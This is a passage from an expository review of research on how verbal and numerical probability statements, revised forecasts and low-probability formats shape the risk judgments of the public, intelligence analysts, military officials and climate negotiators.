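| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

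The numerical range worked like a positive phrase, so "a 1% chance" is probably a positive wording too, and a more precise one.

The researchers had expected the positive statements to cause more concern about climate change, but the differences in the last column were not significant. One participant suggested that "unlikely" might itself be alarming, because it sounded as if somebody was denying the danger. In experiment 6, the researchers instead asked 873 people how much concern and action the statement was meant to cause, and "a small probability" scored higher than "unlikely". In their discussion, they write that "unlikely" reduced concerns. This goes further than their results allow, because experiment 6 measured how readers see the author's intentions, and the only reported test of the concern people felt themselves found no significant effect.

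The findings on scientific agreement also need careful interpretation. A participant who believes that most scientists expect severe warming might say that few would agree with "it is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C", simply because the sentence seems wrong to her. Experiment 6 fits this explanation, since "unlikely" lowered expected agreement when the forecast was for less warming than people already expected, but had no significant effect when it was for 4.1°C in the UK under high emissions. Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes are usually worse than people expect, so positive wording may do little to increase perceived consensus about them, though its effect on attention seems much more dependable.

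Juanchich and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people tend to call a 30% probability "unlikely" when it follows an estimate of 50%, but "a chance" when it follows an estimate of 10%. Speakers therefore use negative phrases to correct an estimate downwards and positive ones to correct it upwards. If an official hears that an event is "unlikely" just after its probability has tripled, she could reasonably think the scientists are playing down the risk. "There is now a small chance" would suit a rising probability better.

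### From wording to decisions

The clearest evidence that directionality affects decisions comes from a 2020 study by Juanchich and colleagues. In it, 55 volunteers from a university's pool played a landslide expert. Each read 48 forecasts and decided after each whether to evacuate the area. Half the forecasts used the IPCC's terms, such as "unlikely", and half used positive versions, such as "a small probability". A computer then drew the outcome, with a chance of 1%, 10%, 33% or 66% depending on the phrase.

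A player gained 20 points for evacuating before a landslide and lost 5 for evacuating needlessly. Staying lost 50 points if a landslide came and nothing if it didn't. If the chance of a landslide is p, evacuating is worth 20p − 5(1 − p) points on average and staying is worth −50p. Evacuating is therefore better when p is above 6.7%, which is true of every probability level except 1%.

The players evacuated more often after positive forecasts than after negative ones, at all four levels. After positive forecasts, they failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions, compared with 11% after negative forecasts, but evacuated needlessly in 31%, compared with 17%. Positive wording thus led to more mistakes overall (37% against 28%), but the mistakes were less serious, and the players scored more points.

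That result depends on the scoring. In every 100 decisions, positive wording prevented about 5 failures. Preventing a failure turned a loss of 50 points into a gain of 20, so the players gained roughly 350 points. Positive wording also caused about 14 more needless evacuations, which lost them 5 points each, or about 70 in total. If each needless evacuation had lost them 25 points, the same choices would have brought no benefit. The researchers accept that negative wording may be better where false alarms do more harm than missed events.

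Their data also give less support for positive wording at very low probabilities than overall. Positive wording raised scores for the 33% and 66% forecasts, but the two wordings led to similar scores at 1% and 10%. No landslide happened in the 1% condition, so every evacuation was wasted. An adviser who replaces "exceptionally unlikely" with "an exceptionally small probability" may draw more attention to the risk, but this experiment doesn't show whether better decisions will follow.

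### How the outcome changes the meaning

Most official scales assume that an event either happens or doesn't. But many climate outcomes are amounts, such as metres of sea level or degrees of warming, and people use probability words differently for amounts. When choosing an example of an "unlikely" rise in experiment 2 of the 2025 study, most participants picked one that none of the 200 model runs had produced. Yet 86% of the sample could read the chart correctly, and they were just as likely to make this choice as those who couldn't.

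Psychologists call this the extremity effect, and it applies to several other words. In a paper on how people predict quantities, Juanchich et al. explain that people asked what is "possible" also choose values near the end of the range, while people asked what is "certain" choose the minimum. The effect has limits, since they also found that people prefer to predict middle outcomes when they choose for themselves.

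A scientist may call a one-metre rise "unlikely" in an official report because 15% of her models produce it. A reader who takes "unlikely" to describe values that no model produces will treat the rise as impossible. Adding the probability in brackets may not solve this problem. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes*, examined the effect with geological hazards and with formats that combine words and numbers. Juanchich and colleagues (2025) list this study among those in which people chose values from beyond the possible range.

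"Can" causes the opposite problem. In one of Teigen's experiments, people saw how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted and completed the sentence "The battery can last for … hours". They tended to choose extreme values, which very few batteries had reached. Teigen expected "could" to work the same way. A newspaper that writes "sea level could rise by two metres" has therefore probably picked a figure from the top of the range, and readers can't tell from "could" how improbable that figure is. People still rely on "can" to explain risks. When Teigen and his colleagues asked why mountain climbing is risky, people said that you can fall and be killed. In answering questions of this kind, they seldom mentioned how often the harm occurs.

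Neither Teigen's lecture nor the two papers on negative wording report a test of "cannot be ruled out", although the phrase is common in official warnings. It contains two negatives, so it might direct attention to the outcome, as "possible" does. Teigen's sentence-completion test could settle this with little effort. The phrase might also suggest that somebody has tried to dismiss the outcome and failed.

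The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret a phrase for its probability. In experiments published in 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people gave the same phrase a higher number when it described a severe outcome than when it described a more neutral one. Wintle and colleagues mention infection and death as contexts that differ in this way. Severe events are often rarer, though, and a reader who knows this may lower her estimate. These two influences are hard to separate outside an experiment, and an author who uses only words can't control either. An official who reads that a pandemic and a power cut are both "very unlikely" may have two different probabilities in mind, even if the scientists meant the same one.

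### Credibility after an improbable event

When an event that was given a 5% chance happens, the public may think the forecaster was wrong, even though such events should happen about once in every 20 cases. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, tested which format then does the least damage to the forecaster's credibility. They compared words, single numbers, wide and narrow numerical ranges, and mixtures of words and numbers. The forecasters who consistently lost the least credibility were those who had used numbers, whether a single number or a range.

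Many forecasters believe that vague language protects them if they turn out to be wrong. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research in which people preferred to give probabilities in words, partly for this reason. The same people usually prefer to receive numbers from others.

Directionality may explain part of the advantage of numbers, since people tend to read even a low number as a positive statement. In an early experiment, Teigen described two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second had the higher probability in mind. But when Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds said the first forecaster had been more right, apparently because "possible" is the more positive phrase.

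The participants in the landslide game reacted similarly. Juanchich and colleagues asked them to imagine that a community had stayed put after a forecast and suffered many casualties. Participants blamed the forecaster less, and trusted the next forecast more, if the original forecast had been worded positively.

No format should completely protect a forecaster from losing trust when an improbable event happens. If one expert gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it happens, readers have good reason to trust the second expert more, because that expert gave it ten times the probability. Readers can't make this comparison if both experts say "unlikely", because the word covers both probabilities.

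### What samples of the public can show about officials

Nearly all these participants were members of the public or students. Most of those in the 2025 experiments by Juanchich and colleagues spent only a few minutes on the task, and nothing depended on their answers. Officials may read a report several times, ask its authors what they meant, and discuss it with colleagues before deciding. They also have budgets and reputations at stake.

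Government officials may still show some of these effects, because they learned words such as "unlikely" from the same everyday conversations as everyone else. Wintle and colleagues also point out that many people who use intelligence reports have no training in the official scales. Education and familiarity with the IPCC did not change the effect on perceived agreement in experiment 5, and people who rated themselves as well informed about climate change were no less affected in experiment 6. However, these were laypeople rating their own knowledge, and a minister's scientific adviser knows far more. People who were better with numbers did come somewhat closer to the official ranges in the study by Wintle and colleagues.

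The direction of an effect is more likely than its size to hold outside the experiment. In a British sample, 97% gave reasons against an "unlikely" outcome, which is good evidence about the English word. Positive wording cut failures to evacuate from 11% to 6%, but this is much weaker evidence of what a civil protection agency would do, since the figures depend on 55 volunteers and on the points they could win. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), advisers to the European Food Safety Authority, called the whole field under-researched in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. They recommended that all future studies include people who make decisions about risk, because these people may reach different conclusions depending on how scientists express the uncertainty.

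## Experiments on small numbers and rising forecasts

An adviser who writes "0.1%" instead of "exceptionally unlikely" states the probability precisely, but the reader still has to judge whether 0.1% is a lot. If the adviser later raises the figure to 1%, the reader must also work out what the increase means and whether to expect another. Psychologists have mostly studied these problems separately, in experiments on very small numbers and experiments on changing forecasts.

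### Why 0.1% and 1% can feel the same

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and tested whether they could compare the safety of different plants. The researchers also compared the plants with other risks, such as death in a car accident. They concluded that people need "fairly rich context information" to judge differences between low probabilities. People seem to need comparison scenarios at known points on the probability scale, which let them draw on their own feelings about risk.

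The researchers explained this with evaluability, a concept from psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues. A number is evaluable if the reader can tell whether it is good or bad. Most people can evaluate a temperature of 35°C, but few could say whether a yearly accident risk of 0.003% is good or bad for a chemical plant, and 0.0003% would probably leave the same vague impression. Comparisons can help, but they can also push readers towards a conclusion. *“R” you getting this?*, a paper on how the public understands infection statistics, suggests that people may judge their own risk better if they also see the average person's, but that learning they are above or below average may distort their view of a treatment.

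Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found that raising an ambiguous probability of loss by a factor of 1,000 barely changed what people would pay for insurance. Suppose a homeowner could lose $100,000. The expected loss is 10 cents at a probability of 1 in a million and $100 at 1 in 1,000. A homeowner who would pay $20 for insurance in both cases would be paying 200 times the expected loss in the first and a fifth of it in the second.

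Many of the people Schade and colleagues studied would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. People's level of worry explained their offers much better than their estimates of the probability of loss. Those who offer nothing may be treating the risk as zero, while those who offer a lot may be paying to stop worrying. Neither group has much reason to change its offer when a small probability rises slightly.

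These results are compatible with a standard finding in psychology, which *Exaggerated Risk* summarises, that people give small probabilities too much weight in risky decisions. People can overweight small probabilities and still respond too little to the differences between them. For example, someone might treat a 0.1% chance as if it were 1%, and a 1% chance as if it were 4%. She would overreact to both, but respond to a tenfold increase as if it were only fourfold.

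Strong emotions seem to make this worse. Sunstein (2002) cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee as evidence that variations in probability "matter relatively little" once an outcome triggers emotion. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* describes the same result more strongly, as insensitivity to differences as wide as that between 1% and 99%. Sunstein's version is probably safer, since people probably wouldn't treat a nearly certain disaster exactly like a remote one. Either way, a vivid description of a catastrophe may make readers pay less attention to its probability.

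An official who reads "0.1%" one year and "1%" the next, with no comparison either time, may react the same way to both. Familiar comparisons can help her tell them apart. The yearly chance of dying in a rich country is about 1%, the figure Quiggin used, and the chance of tossing ten heads in a row is about 0.1%. The coin comparison is accurate but probably won't change how anyone feels about the risk. The comparison with deaths is more meaningful, but those deaths happen one at a time across a whole country, while a catastrophe may kill many people at once. An adviser should therefore say that the comparison concerns only the probability.

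### "1 in X", percentages and risk ratios

Most research on numerical formats comes from medicine, where doctors have to explain small risks to patients. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) summarises this research for people who design leaflets and other aids for patients. Its fourteen authors reached their recommendations by expert consensus, without a systematic review. The table applies their findings to a rise from 0.1% to 1%.

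| Way of writing the rise | Findings from health research |
|---|---|
| From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Harder to understand, and makes risks seem higher |
| From 1 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000 | Easier to compare, because the denominator stays the same |
| From 0.1% to 1% | Percentages work better than frequencies for comparing separate events, but decimals can cause trouble |
| Ten times as likely | Ratios tend to magnify the perceived change and reduce understanding |
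| 0.9 percentage points more than the starting 0.1% | Stating the increase after the starting level lowers perceived risk |

Trevena and colleagues consider the evidence against the "1 in X" format strong and advise against using it for any task. One difficulty is that X gets smaller as the risk gets bigger. When the published odds for the asteroid Bennu went from 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 1,750, a hurried reader could easily have thought the danger had fallen. With a common denominator, the odds rose from about 37 to 57 in 100,000, which is easier to compare. But people understand and remember small denominators such as 100 better than large ones such as 10,000, so no format is ideal for very rare events.

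Researchers disagree about whether people find percentages below 1 especially hard. Trevena and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may come from moving decimal points, as in converting 1 in 1,000 to a percentage, and that people may understand "0.1%" well enough when they only have to read it. They also report that people tend to see a risk as higher when it is given as a frequency than as the equivalent percentage, possibly more so when the percentage is small. An agency that writes "0.1%" in one report and "10 in 1,000" in the next could make the increase look larger than it is just by changing the format. Giving both formats each time seems to have no advantage.

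The medical evidence on risk ratios is mostly about the benefits of treatment. Patients tend to think a drug does more when they read that it lowers their risk by 30% than when they read the same reduction in percentage points, and this difference appears when the starting risk is small. A minister who hears only that a disaster has become "ten times as likely" could overestimate the change in the same way. But if the probability rose from 0.1% to 1%, stating only the increase of 0.9 percentage points makes it sound trivial, even when the new probability is high enough to make protection worth buying.

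Trevena and colleagues recommend giving the absolute risks and, if possible, the absolute increase. "From 0.1% to 1%" follows the first part of this advice and lets readers work out the ratio. The medical studies can't show how alarmed a minister should be, since a format that lowers perceived risk doesn't necessarily make the perception more accurate. But she needs the absolute probability to judge whether protection is worth its cost.

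### Time windows and separate causes

Trevena and colleagues warn against the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't state the period or the group of people it describes. A patient may mistake a yearly risk for a lifetime risk. They recommend wording such as "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes".

People can misunderstand a probability even when told what period it covers. In interviews described in *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, some participants confused their probability of disease with the seven years it covered. Participants also tended to see risks of 12–23% as rather low, partly because they relied more on what they knew about their own health than on the number. An official who thinks her country is well prepared might similarly discount a national estimate.

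A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years and a 33% chance in 40, by the formula for accumulated risk given earlier. The longer windows describe the same danger with numbers people can evaluate more easily. The interviews suggest that a larger number doesn't guarantee a stronger reaction, but they can't isolate the effect of the window. Isolating it takes an experiment in which one group sees "1% a year" and another sees "26% over 30 years" for the same flood.

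If the risk of an event rises from 0.1% to 1% a year and stays there, the chance of it happening at least once in 30 years rises from 3% to 26%. An adviser can give both pairs of numbers, as long as she labels the periods and doesn't compare last year's yearly figure with this year's 30-year figure. If the yearly risk is still rising, 26% is too low.

An adviser may also divide a risk by cause. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports six experiments on an earlier finding by Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor that people think an outcome is less likely after they read the separate probability of each way it could happen. At least part of the effect came from a small proportion of participants who gave very low answers, and some participants were unaware of the total probability. If a disaster could happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a chance of 0.1%, the total is 1%, but a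 reader who looks only at the list may estimate something closer to 0.1%. Helping participants understand the numbers reduced the effect, so an adviser who lists the causes should also give the total.

### The trend effect

A reader who sees "from 0.1% to 1%" can compare the new estimate with the old one. But people also use the old estimate to guess the next one, and they tend to expect a forecast that has been revised once to be revised again in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen (2015) called this the trend effect in *Forecasting forecasts*.

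In their first study, 62 students at the University of Oslo read about a fictional climate scientist who had estimated the chance of about 3°C of warming by 2100. In 2013 she put it at 70%. Half the students read that she had said 60% in 2000, and the other half that she had said 80%. When the researchers asked what she would say in ten years' time, students who had seen her estimate rise answered 75.4% on average, and those who had seen it fall answered 62.2%. The same students also predicted her next estimate of sea level rise. They expected 50.1 centimetres if her estimate had risen from 20 to 40, and 36.9 centimetres if it had fallen from 60 to 40. Only 16% of the answers in the study repeated her latest estimate.

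People might reasonably expect another revision if they think experts change their minds too slowly. To test this explanation, Hohle and Teigen told some of the 243 Americans in their second study that the forecasts came from a computer model and others that they came from a scientist. Most people in both groups expected the trend to continue. The evidence is weaker for upward revisions in the computer group, where 63% expected another rise but some very low answers brought the average down to 69.2%, just below the latest forecast.

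The phrase "about 3°C" may have been part of the problem. A scientist who becomes more worried could reasonably lower her probability of "about 3°C" because she now expects 4°C. The third study, with 101 Norwegian students, avoided this problem. The researchers asked 46 of them about the chance that farmland would yield at least 500 kilograms of grain per 1,000 square metres in 2100, and asked the rest how large the yield would be. Among the 46, the trend effect remained in both directions. The table gives the results for the studies that used percentages.

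| Forecast | Revision | Average expected next | Expected another change in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming, by a scientist (study 1) | 60% to 70% | 75.4% | 78% |
| | 80% to 70% | 62.2% | 66% |
| Warming, by a scientist (study 2) | 60% to 70% | 76.7% | 83% |
| | 80% to 70% | 63.8% | 65% |
| Warming, by a computer (study 2) | 60% to 70% | 69.2% | 63% |
| | 80% to 70% | 59.5% | 74% |
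| Grain yield (study 3) | 50% to 60% | 65.3% | 73% |
| | 70% to 60% | 48.3% | 88% |
| Earthquake risk, one city shown (study 5) | 20% to 35% | 40.2% | 70% |
| | 60% to 45% | 36.1% | 75% |

In the fourth study, 78 students compared three mountains that all had a yellow, or moderate, landslide risk. Two weeks earlier, one had been green, one yellow and one red. Most students (61%) thought people living below the mountain that had risen from green to yellow would be the most worried, while 28% chose the one that had fallen from red to yellow. The questionnaire didn't allow ties, which pushed students to use the earlier colours. When asked which landslide would surprise them more, the students split almost evenly between the two.

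The fifth study, with 210 Americans, tested whether the trend matters more than the level of risk. Participants who saw only one city were about equally worried whether its earthquake risk had risen from 20% to 35% or fallen from 60% to 45%. Those who saw the cities side by side worried less about the city at 35%, because they could see that its risk was lower. They still expected the next estimates for the two cities to be almost the same, at around 40%. Comparing a risk with other current risks therefore seems to help people judge how serious it is, but does little to stop them from extending the trend.

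In the first study, students who believed more strongly in human-caused climate change expected the scientist to give higher probabilities of warming, whichever way she had revised her forecast. If this holds for officials, a minister who already fears a risk could be much more likely than one who doubts it to take a rise from 0.1% to 1% as a sign of further increases.

### When expecting another rise makes sense

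When the forecast probability of a fixed event, such as 3°C of warming by 2100, has risen, it is usually a mistake to expect it to rise further. A good forecaster's estimate already includes any growth she can foresee, so her revisions should have no predictable trend. Hohle and Teigen argue that readers who expect a trend imply that they know more about the future than the expert does. They suggest that people confuse a change in a forecast with a change in the world. If the sea had risen from 20 to 40 centimetres because ice was melting, it would be reasonable to expect it to keep rising. But if a scientist raised her forecast from 20 to 40 centimetres after correcting an error in her model, there would be no reason to expect another error in the same direction.

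This argument applies less well to the last two studies, because the landslide and earthquake ratings described current danger. If heavy rain has raised a mountain's rating from green to yellow and is still falling, residents have good reason to expect red. The researchers deliberately gave participants little background, so participants couldn't tell whether the cause of the change was still present. Extending the trend is less clearly an error here than in the warming and grain studies.

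Readers may also have evidence that a particular forecaster is slow to adjust. If an agency has raised its estimate for the same event and date six times in a row, a seventh rise is a reasonable guess. Participants had only a single revision to go on, which is much weaker evidence.

The trend effect leads people to expect a rising forecast to keep rising, and this error is worse for rare events. Sam Maglio, a marketing researcher who studies changing probabilities, said that an estimate of 30% is "equally likely to go up or down or stay flat", as quoted in Medical Xpress' *New research uncovers why an increase in probability feels riskier* (2016). This is a useful warning against extending trends, but it isn't quite right for the probability that a rare disaster will happen by a fixed date. That probability usually falls a little while nothing happens, so its next revision is most likely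 to be downwards.

An official who reads that a risk has risen "from 0.1% to 1%" needs to know what the numbers describe. If they are yearly risks and whatever is driving the risk is still growing, she should expect further rises, and her adviser should give her the forecast for later years. If they are an earlier and a later estimate of the chance of a disaster by 2050, the 1% should already include that growth.

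### Closer events and less trusted forecasters

*How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*, by Collins, describes one of Maglio and Evan Polman's experiments on how revised forecasts affect people's feelings and choices. They told 76 people on a university campus that climate change had a 30% chance of driving barn swallows to extinction by 2050. Depending on the group, they said the original estimate had been 20%, 30% or 40%. People who thought the estimate had risen said the extinction felt about 36% closer than those who thought it had fallen, and about 11% closer than those who heard of no change. Downward revisions seem to have had a larger effect than upward ones.

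The two researchers ran ten studies, on subjects that included weather, sport and wine. At a farmers' market they offered people a free bottle of wine, either a cheap one with no risk of contamination or a more expensive one with a 15% chance of being corked. According to Medical Xpress, people were more willing to take the expensive bottle if its risk had fallen from 20% than if it had risen from 10%. Revisions can therefore change choices as well as feelings, at least when people risk only a free bottle of wine.

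*When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2019) tested the limits of the trend effect in four follow-up studies. The effect persisted when participants considered reasons for the revision and when two different experts had made the forecasts. It disappeared when participants saw an earlier forecast that broke the pattern, as in a sequence of 70%, 60% and 70%. A forecaster with a longer history of estimates should therefore publish all of it, since a chart that starts at the lowest point suggests an upward trend that the full record may not support.

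Participants also judged forecasters by the direction of their revisions. When an event happened, they thought a forecast that had dropped from 50% to 40% was less accurate than a single forecast of 40%. This is unfair, because both forecasters ended at 40% and the one who revised had earlier given the event a higher probability. So if an agency correctly lowers its estimate of a rare disaster from 2% to 1% after a quiet year and the disaster then strikes, it may lose more trust than an agency that had only ever said 1%.

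Forecasters who become less certain face a similar penalty. Løhre, Teigen and Hohle (2015), in *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, found that people trusted a climate expert more if her new range was narrower than her old one, and less if it was wider. New evidence about a poorly understood risk may well justify a wider range. If an adviser has to replace "0.1%" with "between 0.1% and 3%", she should explain what she has learned, because readers may otherwise assume she has become less competent.

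### Applying the trend effect to low probabilities

Hohle and Teigen's 2015 trend studies used probabilities from 20% to 80%. The wine experiment went lower, but its lowest figure, 10%, is still ten times the 1% in this example. People may well extend trends among smaller probabilities too, but it isn't clear how far.

The size of the effect depends on whether readers add or multiply. A rise from 60% to 70% looks like an increase of 10 points, so the natural next step is 80% or a little less. After a rise from 0.1% to 1%, readers could add another 0.9 points and expect 1.9%, or multiply by ten again and expect 10%. If protection is worth buying when the probability is above 5%, an official who multiplies will want to buy it immediately, and one who adds will not. The phrase "ten times as likely" might encourage multiplication, which would be another reason not to use a ratio on its own.

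Downward revisions can mislead readers in a different way. If an estimate drops from 1% to 0.1% a year, readers who expect another drop of 0.9 percentage points, which would take it below zero, may conclude that the danger has gone. But a 0.1% annual chance of a large enough loss can still justify protection.

An adviser could try to prevent these errors by explaining the revision directly: "The chance of a collapse by 2050 has risen from 0.1% to 1% because new measurements show that the ice is thinner than we thought. This estimate already includes the warming we expect, so our next one could be higher or lower." This wording gives the absolute probabilities, the time window and the reason for the change, and makes clear that the forecaster has already allowed for future warming. It might not remove the trend effect, which persisted when participants thought about reasons for the revision.

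## Studies of officials, negotiators and intelligence analysts

Most of the experiments described so far used students or members of the public. Researchers have run far fewer with the people who write official estimates or act on them. However, a group of intelligence officials noticed the problem with probability words in their own work in 1951.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned in a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

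Kent then asked the other members of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the sentence, what odds they had meant by it. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. This troubled Kent more than the chairman's misreading did, because the Board had been approving estimates for five months and its members might never have really agreed on any of them.

The agencies reviewed the estimate in May. They noted that the satellite states had become better able to attack with little warning, and repeated that an attack was "a serious possibility". The phrase already covered probabilities from 20% to 80%, so a reader couldn't tell whether the agencies now thought an attack more likely.

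Kent and a colleague drew up a chart of five terms with numerical odds. The lowest, "almost certainly not", meant a chance of 7%, give or take 5 points. The chart had no term for anything rarer, so analysts couldn't have used it to express a rise from 0.1% to 1%. Kent did notice a problem that psychologists later called directionality. He warned that an analyst who calls a 30% chance "improbable" will probably sound more negative than she intends. He also told readers to consider the opposite odds, because an event that analysts call unlikely may still have a one-in-four chance of happening.

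Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at his chart of probability ranges for words and others attacked it, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. He had set the ranges by judgment. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built word scales from evidence of how people interpret the terms. People understood these scales better than the official ones used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence.

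### Officials given words or numbers

An agency could avoid the problem by giving decision makers numbers, but many analysts fear that numbers would make a guess look like a measurement. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern with 407 national security officials at two US military colleges. Most were officers around the rank of colonel, and the rest included diplomats and intelligence staff.

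At the National War College, 208 officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Half read the probabilities in words and half in numbers. In one version of the hostage story, it was "likely" (or 65%) that the hostages were at a certain compound, and "very likely" (or 80%) that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were there. It was "unlikely" (or 35%) that the raid would hurt civilians. The officials then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the operation and for waiting for more information. Another 199 officials at Air University read only this version of the hostage story, and 1,458 members of the public did the same task as the National War College group.

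In the hostage story, numbers lowered support for the raid by 0.92 points at the War College, 0.81 points at Air University and 0.98 points among the public. They also made the Air University group more willing to wait, by nearly a full point. If numbers had created a false sense of rigour, they should have made people keener to act. Averaged over all versions of the three stories, however, support fell by 0.45 points among the public and by only 0.10 points at the War College, where the change was not significant. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mainly from the hostage story.

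The researchers don't know why numbers had this effect. They suggest that people may think harder about risk when they see a number, or may dislike acting on one. The two groups may also have been judging raids with different odds. The researchers converted each word to the midpoint of its official range, but a review they cite found that people usually interpret "likely" as 69%, "very likely" as 85% and "unlikely" as 16%. On those readings, the raid described in words had a 59% chance of rescuing the hostages and a 16% chance of hurting civilians. The raid described in numbers had a 52% chance of rescuing the hostages and a 35% chance of hurting civilians, so it deserved less support.

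For rare events, the same conversion would turn "remote" into about 5%, even if the analyst had meant 0.1%. An agency that moves from words to numbers should ask its analysts for new estimates instead of converting the old ones.

### Officials estimating probabilities themselves

In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked the War College officials to estimate probabilities for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven standard terms. Those who used percentages made errors that were 14% larger on the researchers' main measure and 6% to 17% larger on others.

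The officials who used percentages gave more answers close to 0% or 100%, and this accounted for the difference in accuracy. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the weakest estimators. Among officials who scored better than the median, the format made no significant difference. An agency could therefore probably have its best analysts use numbers with little loss of accuracy, but it would first have to identify them.

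*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) extended this work to 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials attended four colleges, including the War College and the NATO Defense College, and made 63,130 estimates between 2015 and 2023. Most questions were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

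Statements that officials thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

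Officials who answered in words were overconfident too. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The second result is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because 12% is within the range if "remote" covers everything up to 14%, as it did in the 2017 experiment.

Friedman also found that officials tend to believe whatever statement they are asked about. He asked some of them to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others to estimate the chance of the reverse. The two averages should total about 100%, but across 280 such questions they totaled 110%. An official asked about only one feared attack may therefore overestimate its probability, and Friedman recommends that analysts always consider several possibilities together.

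Two minutes of training made officials' estimates more accurate. Before the survey, some officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Their average error score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't read this, but it was still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Longer courses also work, and Friedman cites one in which six instructional videos made intelligence analysts more accurate.

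The survey measured quick personal judgments, which may differ from those an agency publishes. Friedman notes that David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. He suggests that review by colleagues and managers may correct individual overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. But groups can make errors worse if their members think alike.

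Advising analysts to "be less certain" can be a mistake when the event is rare. An analyst who responds by raising a well-supported estimate from 0.3% to 3% makes it ten times too high, which would reverse the right decision in the earlier $200 million example. Friedman's questions were about ordinary political and military facts, where moving an answer towards 50% usually helps. An analyst estimating the chance of a rare disaster should instead move her answer towards the rate at which similar disasters have happened, if that rate is known.

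### Climate negotiators shown model forecasts

Officials usually have an opinion before they see a forecast. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues studied how much a forecast changes that opinion. They interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Over half were active negotiators, and eight led their delegations.

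Each policymaker first gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100: below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C. The interviewer then described a future in which global emissions stay roughly constant after 2030, showed the predictions of 30 climate models for it, and asked for the four probabilities again. Everyone saw a box that covered the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the average. One group saw only the box, another also saw a dot for each model outside it, and a third also saw a dot for every model.

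Only 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' figures almost exactly. Another 61% moved towards them, but usually not far, and 18% didn't change their answers. On the researchers' measure, the average distance between the policymakers' probabilities and the models' fell by about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32.

Bosetti and colleagues seem too strict in arguing that anyone without special knowledge of climate models should have copied the models' figures. The 30 models may share errors, so a careful policymaker could reasonably think that very high or very low warming is more likely than the models imply. Some policymakers may also have doubted that emissions would stay constant, although the interviewer asked them to assume this. Negotiators changed their estimates less than other policymakers did, and the researchers suggest that some may have been reluctant to depart from their country's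 bargaining position.

Seeing a dot for every model brought policymakers' estimates closer to the forecasts in three of the four ranges, but not for warming above 4°C, the range most relevant to extreme outcomes. Even someone who read the chart perfectly couldn't learn much about rare outcomes from it. With 30 models, each dot represents 3.3% of the predictions, so the chart can't show the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance.

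The researchers repeated the experiment with more than 100 MBA students who had trained for a mock climate negotiation. The students started with similar beliefs but moved further towards the forecasts, and the chart format made no significant difference to their responses. Testing the charts only on students would therefore not have shown which one worked best for policymakers.

### How officials compare with other people

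The table compares the officials in these studies with other people who did the same or a similar task.

| Measure | Officials | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| How often statements rated 80% likely were true | 55% | 55% (online public); 75% (Good Judgment Project volunteers) |
| How often statements rated 95% likely were true | 62% | 55% (online public); 85% (Good Judgment Project volunteers) |
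| Extra error from estimating in numbers | 14% | 11% (online public) |
| Adopted the climate models' figures almost exactly | 19% | 25% (MBA students) |

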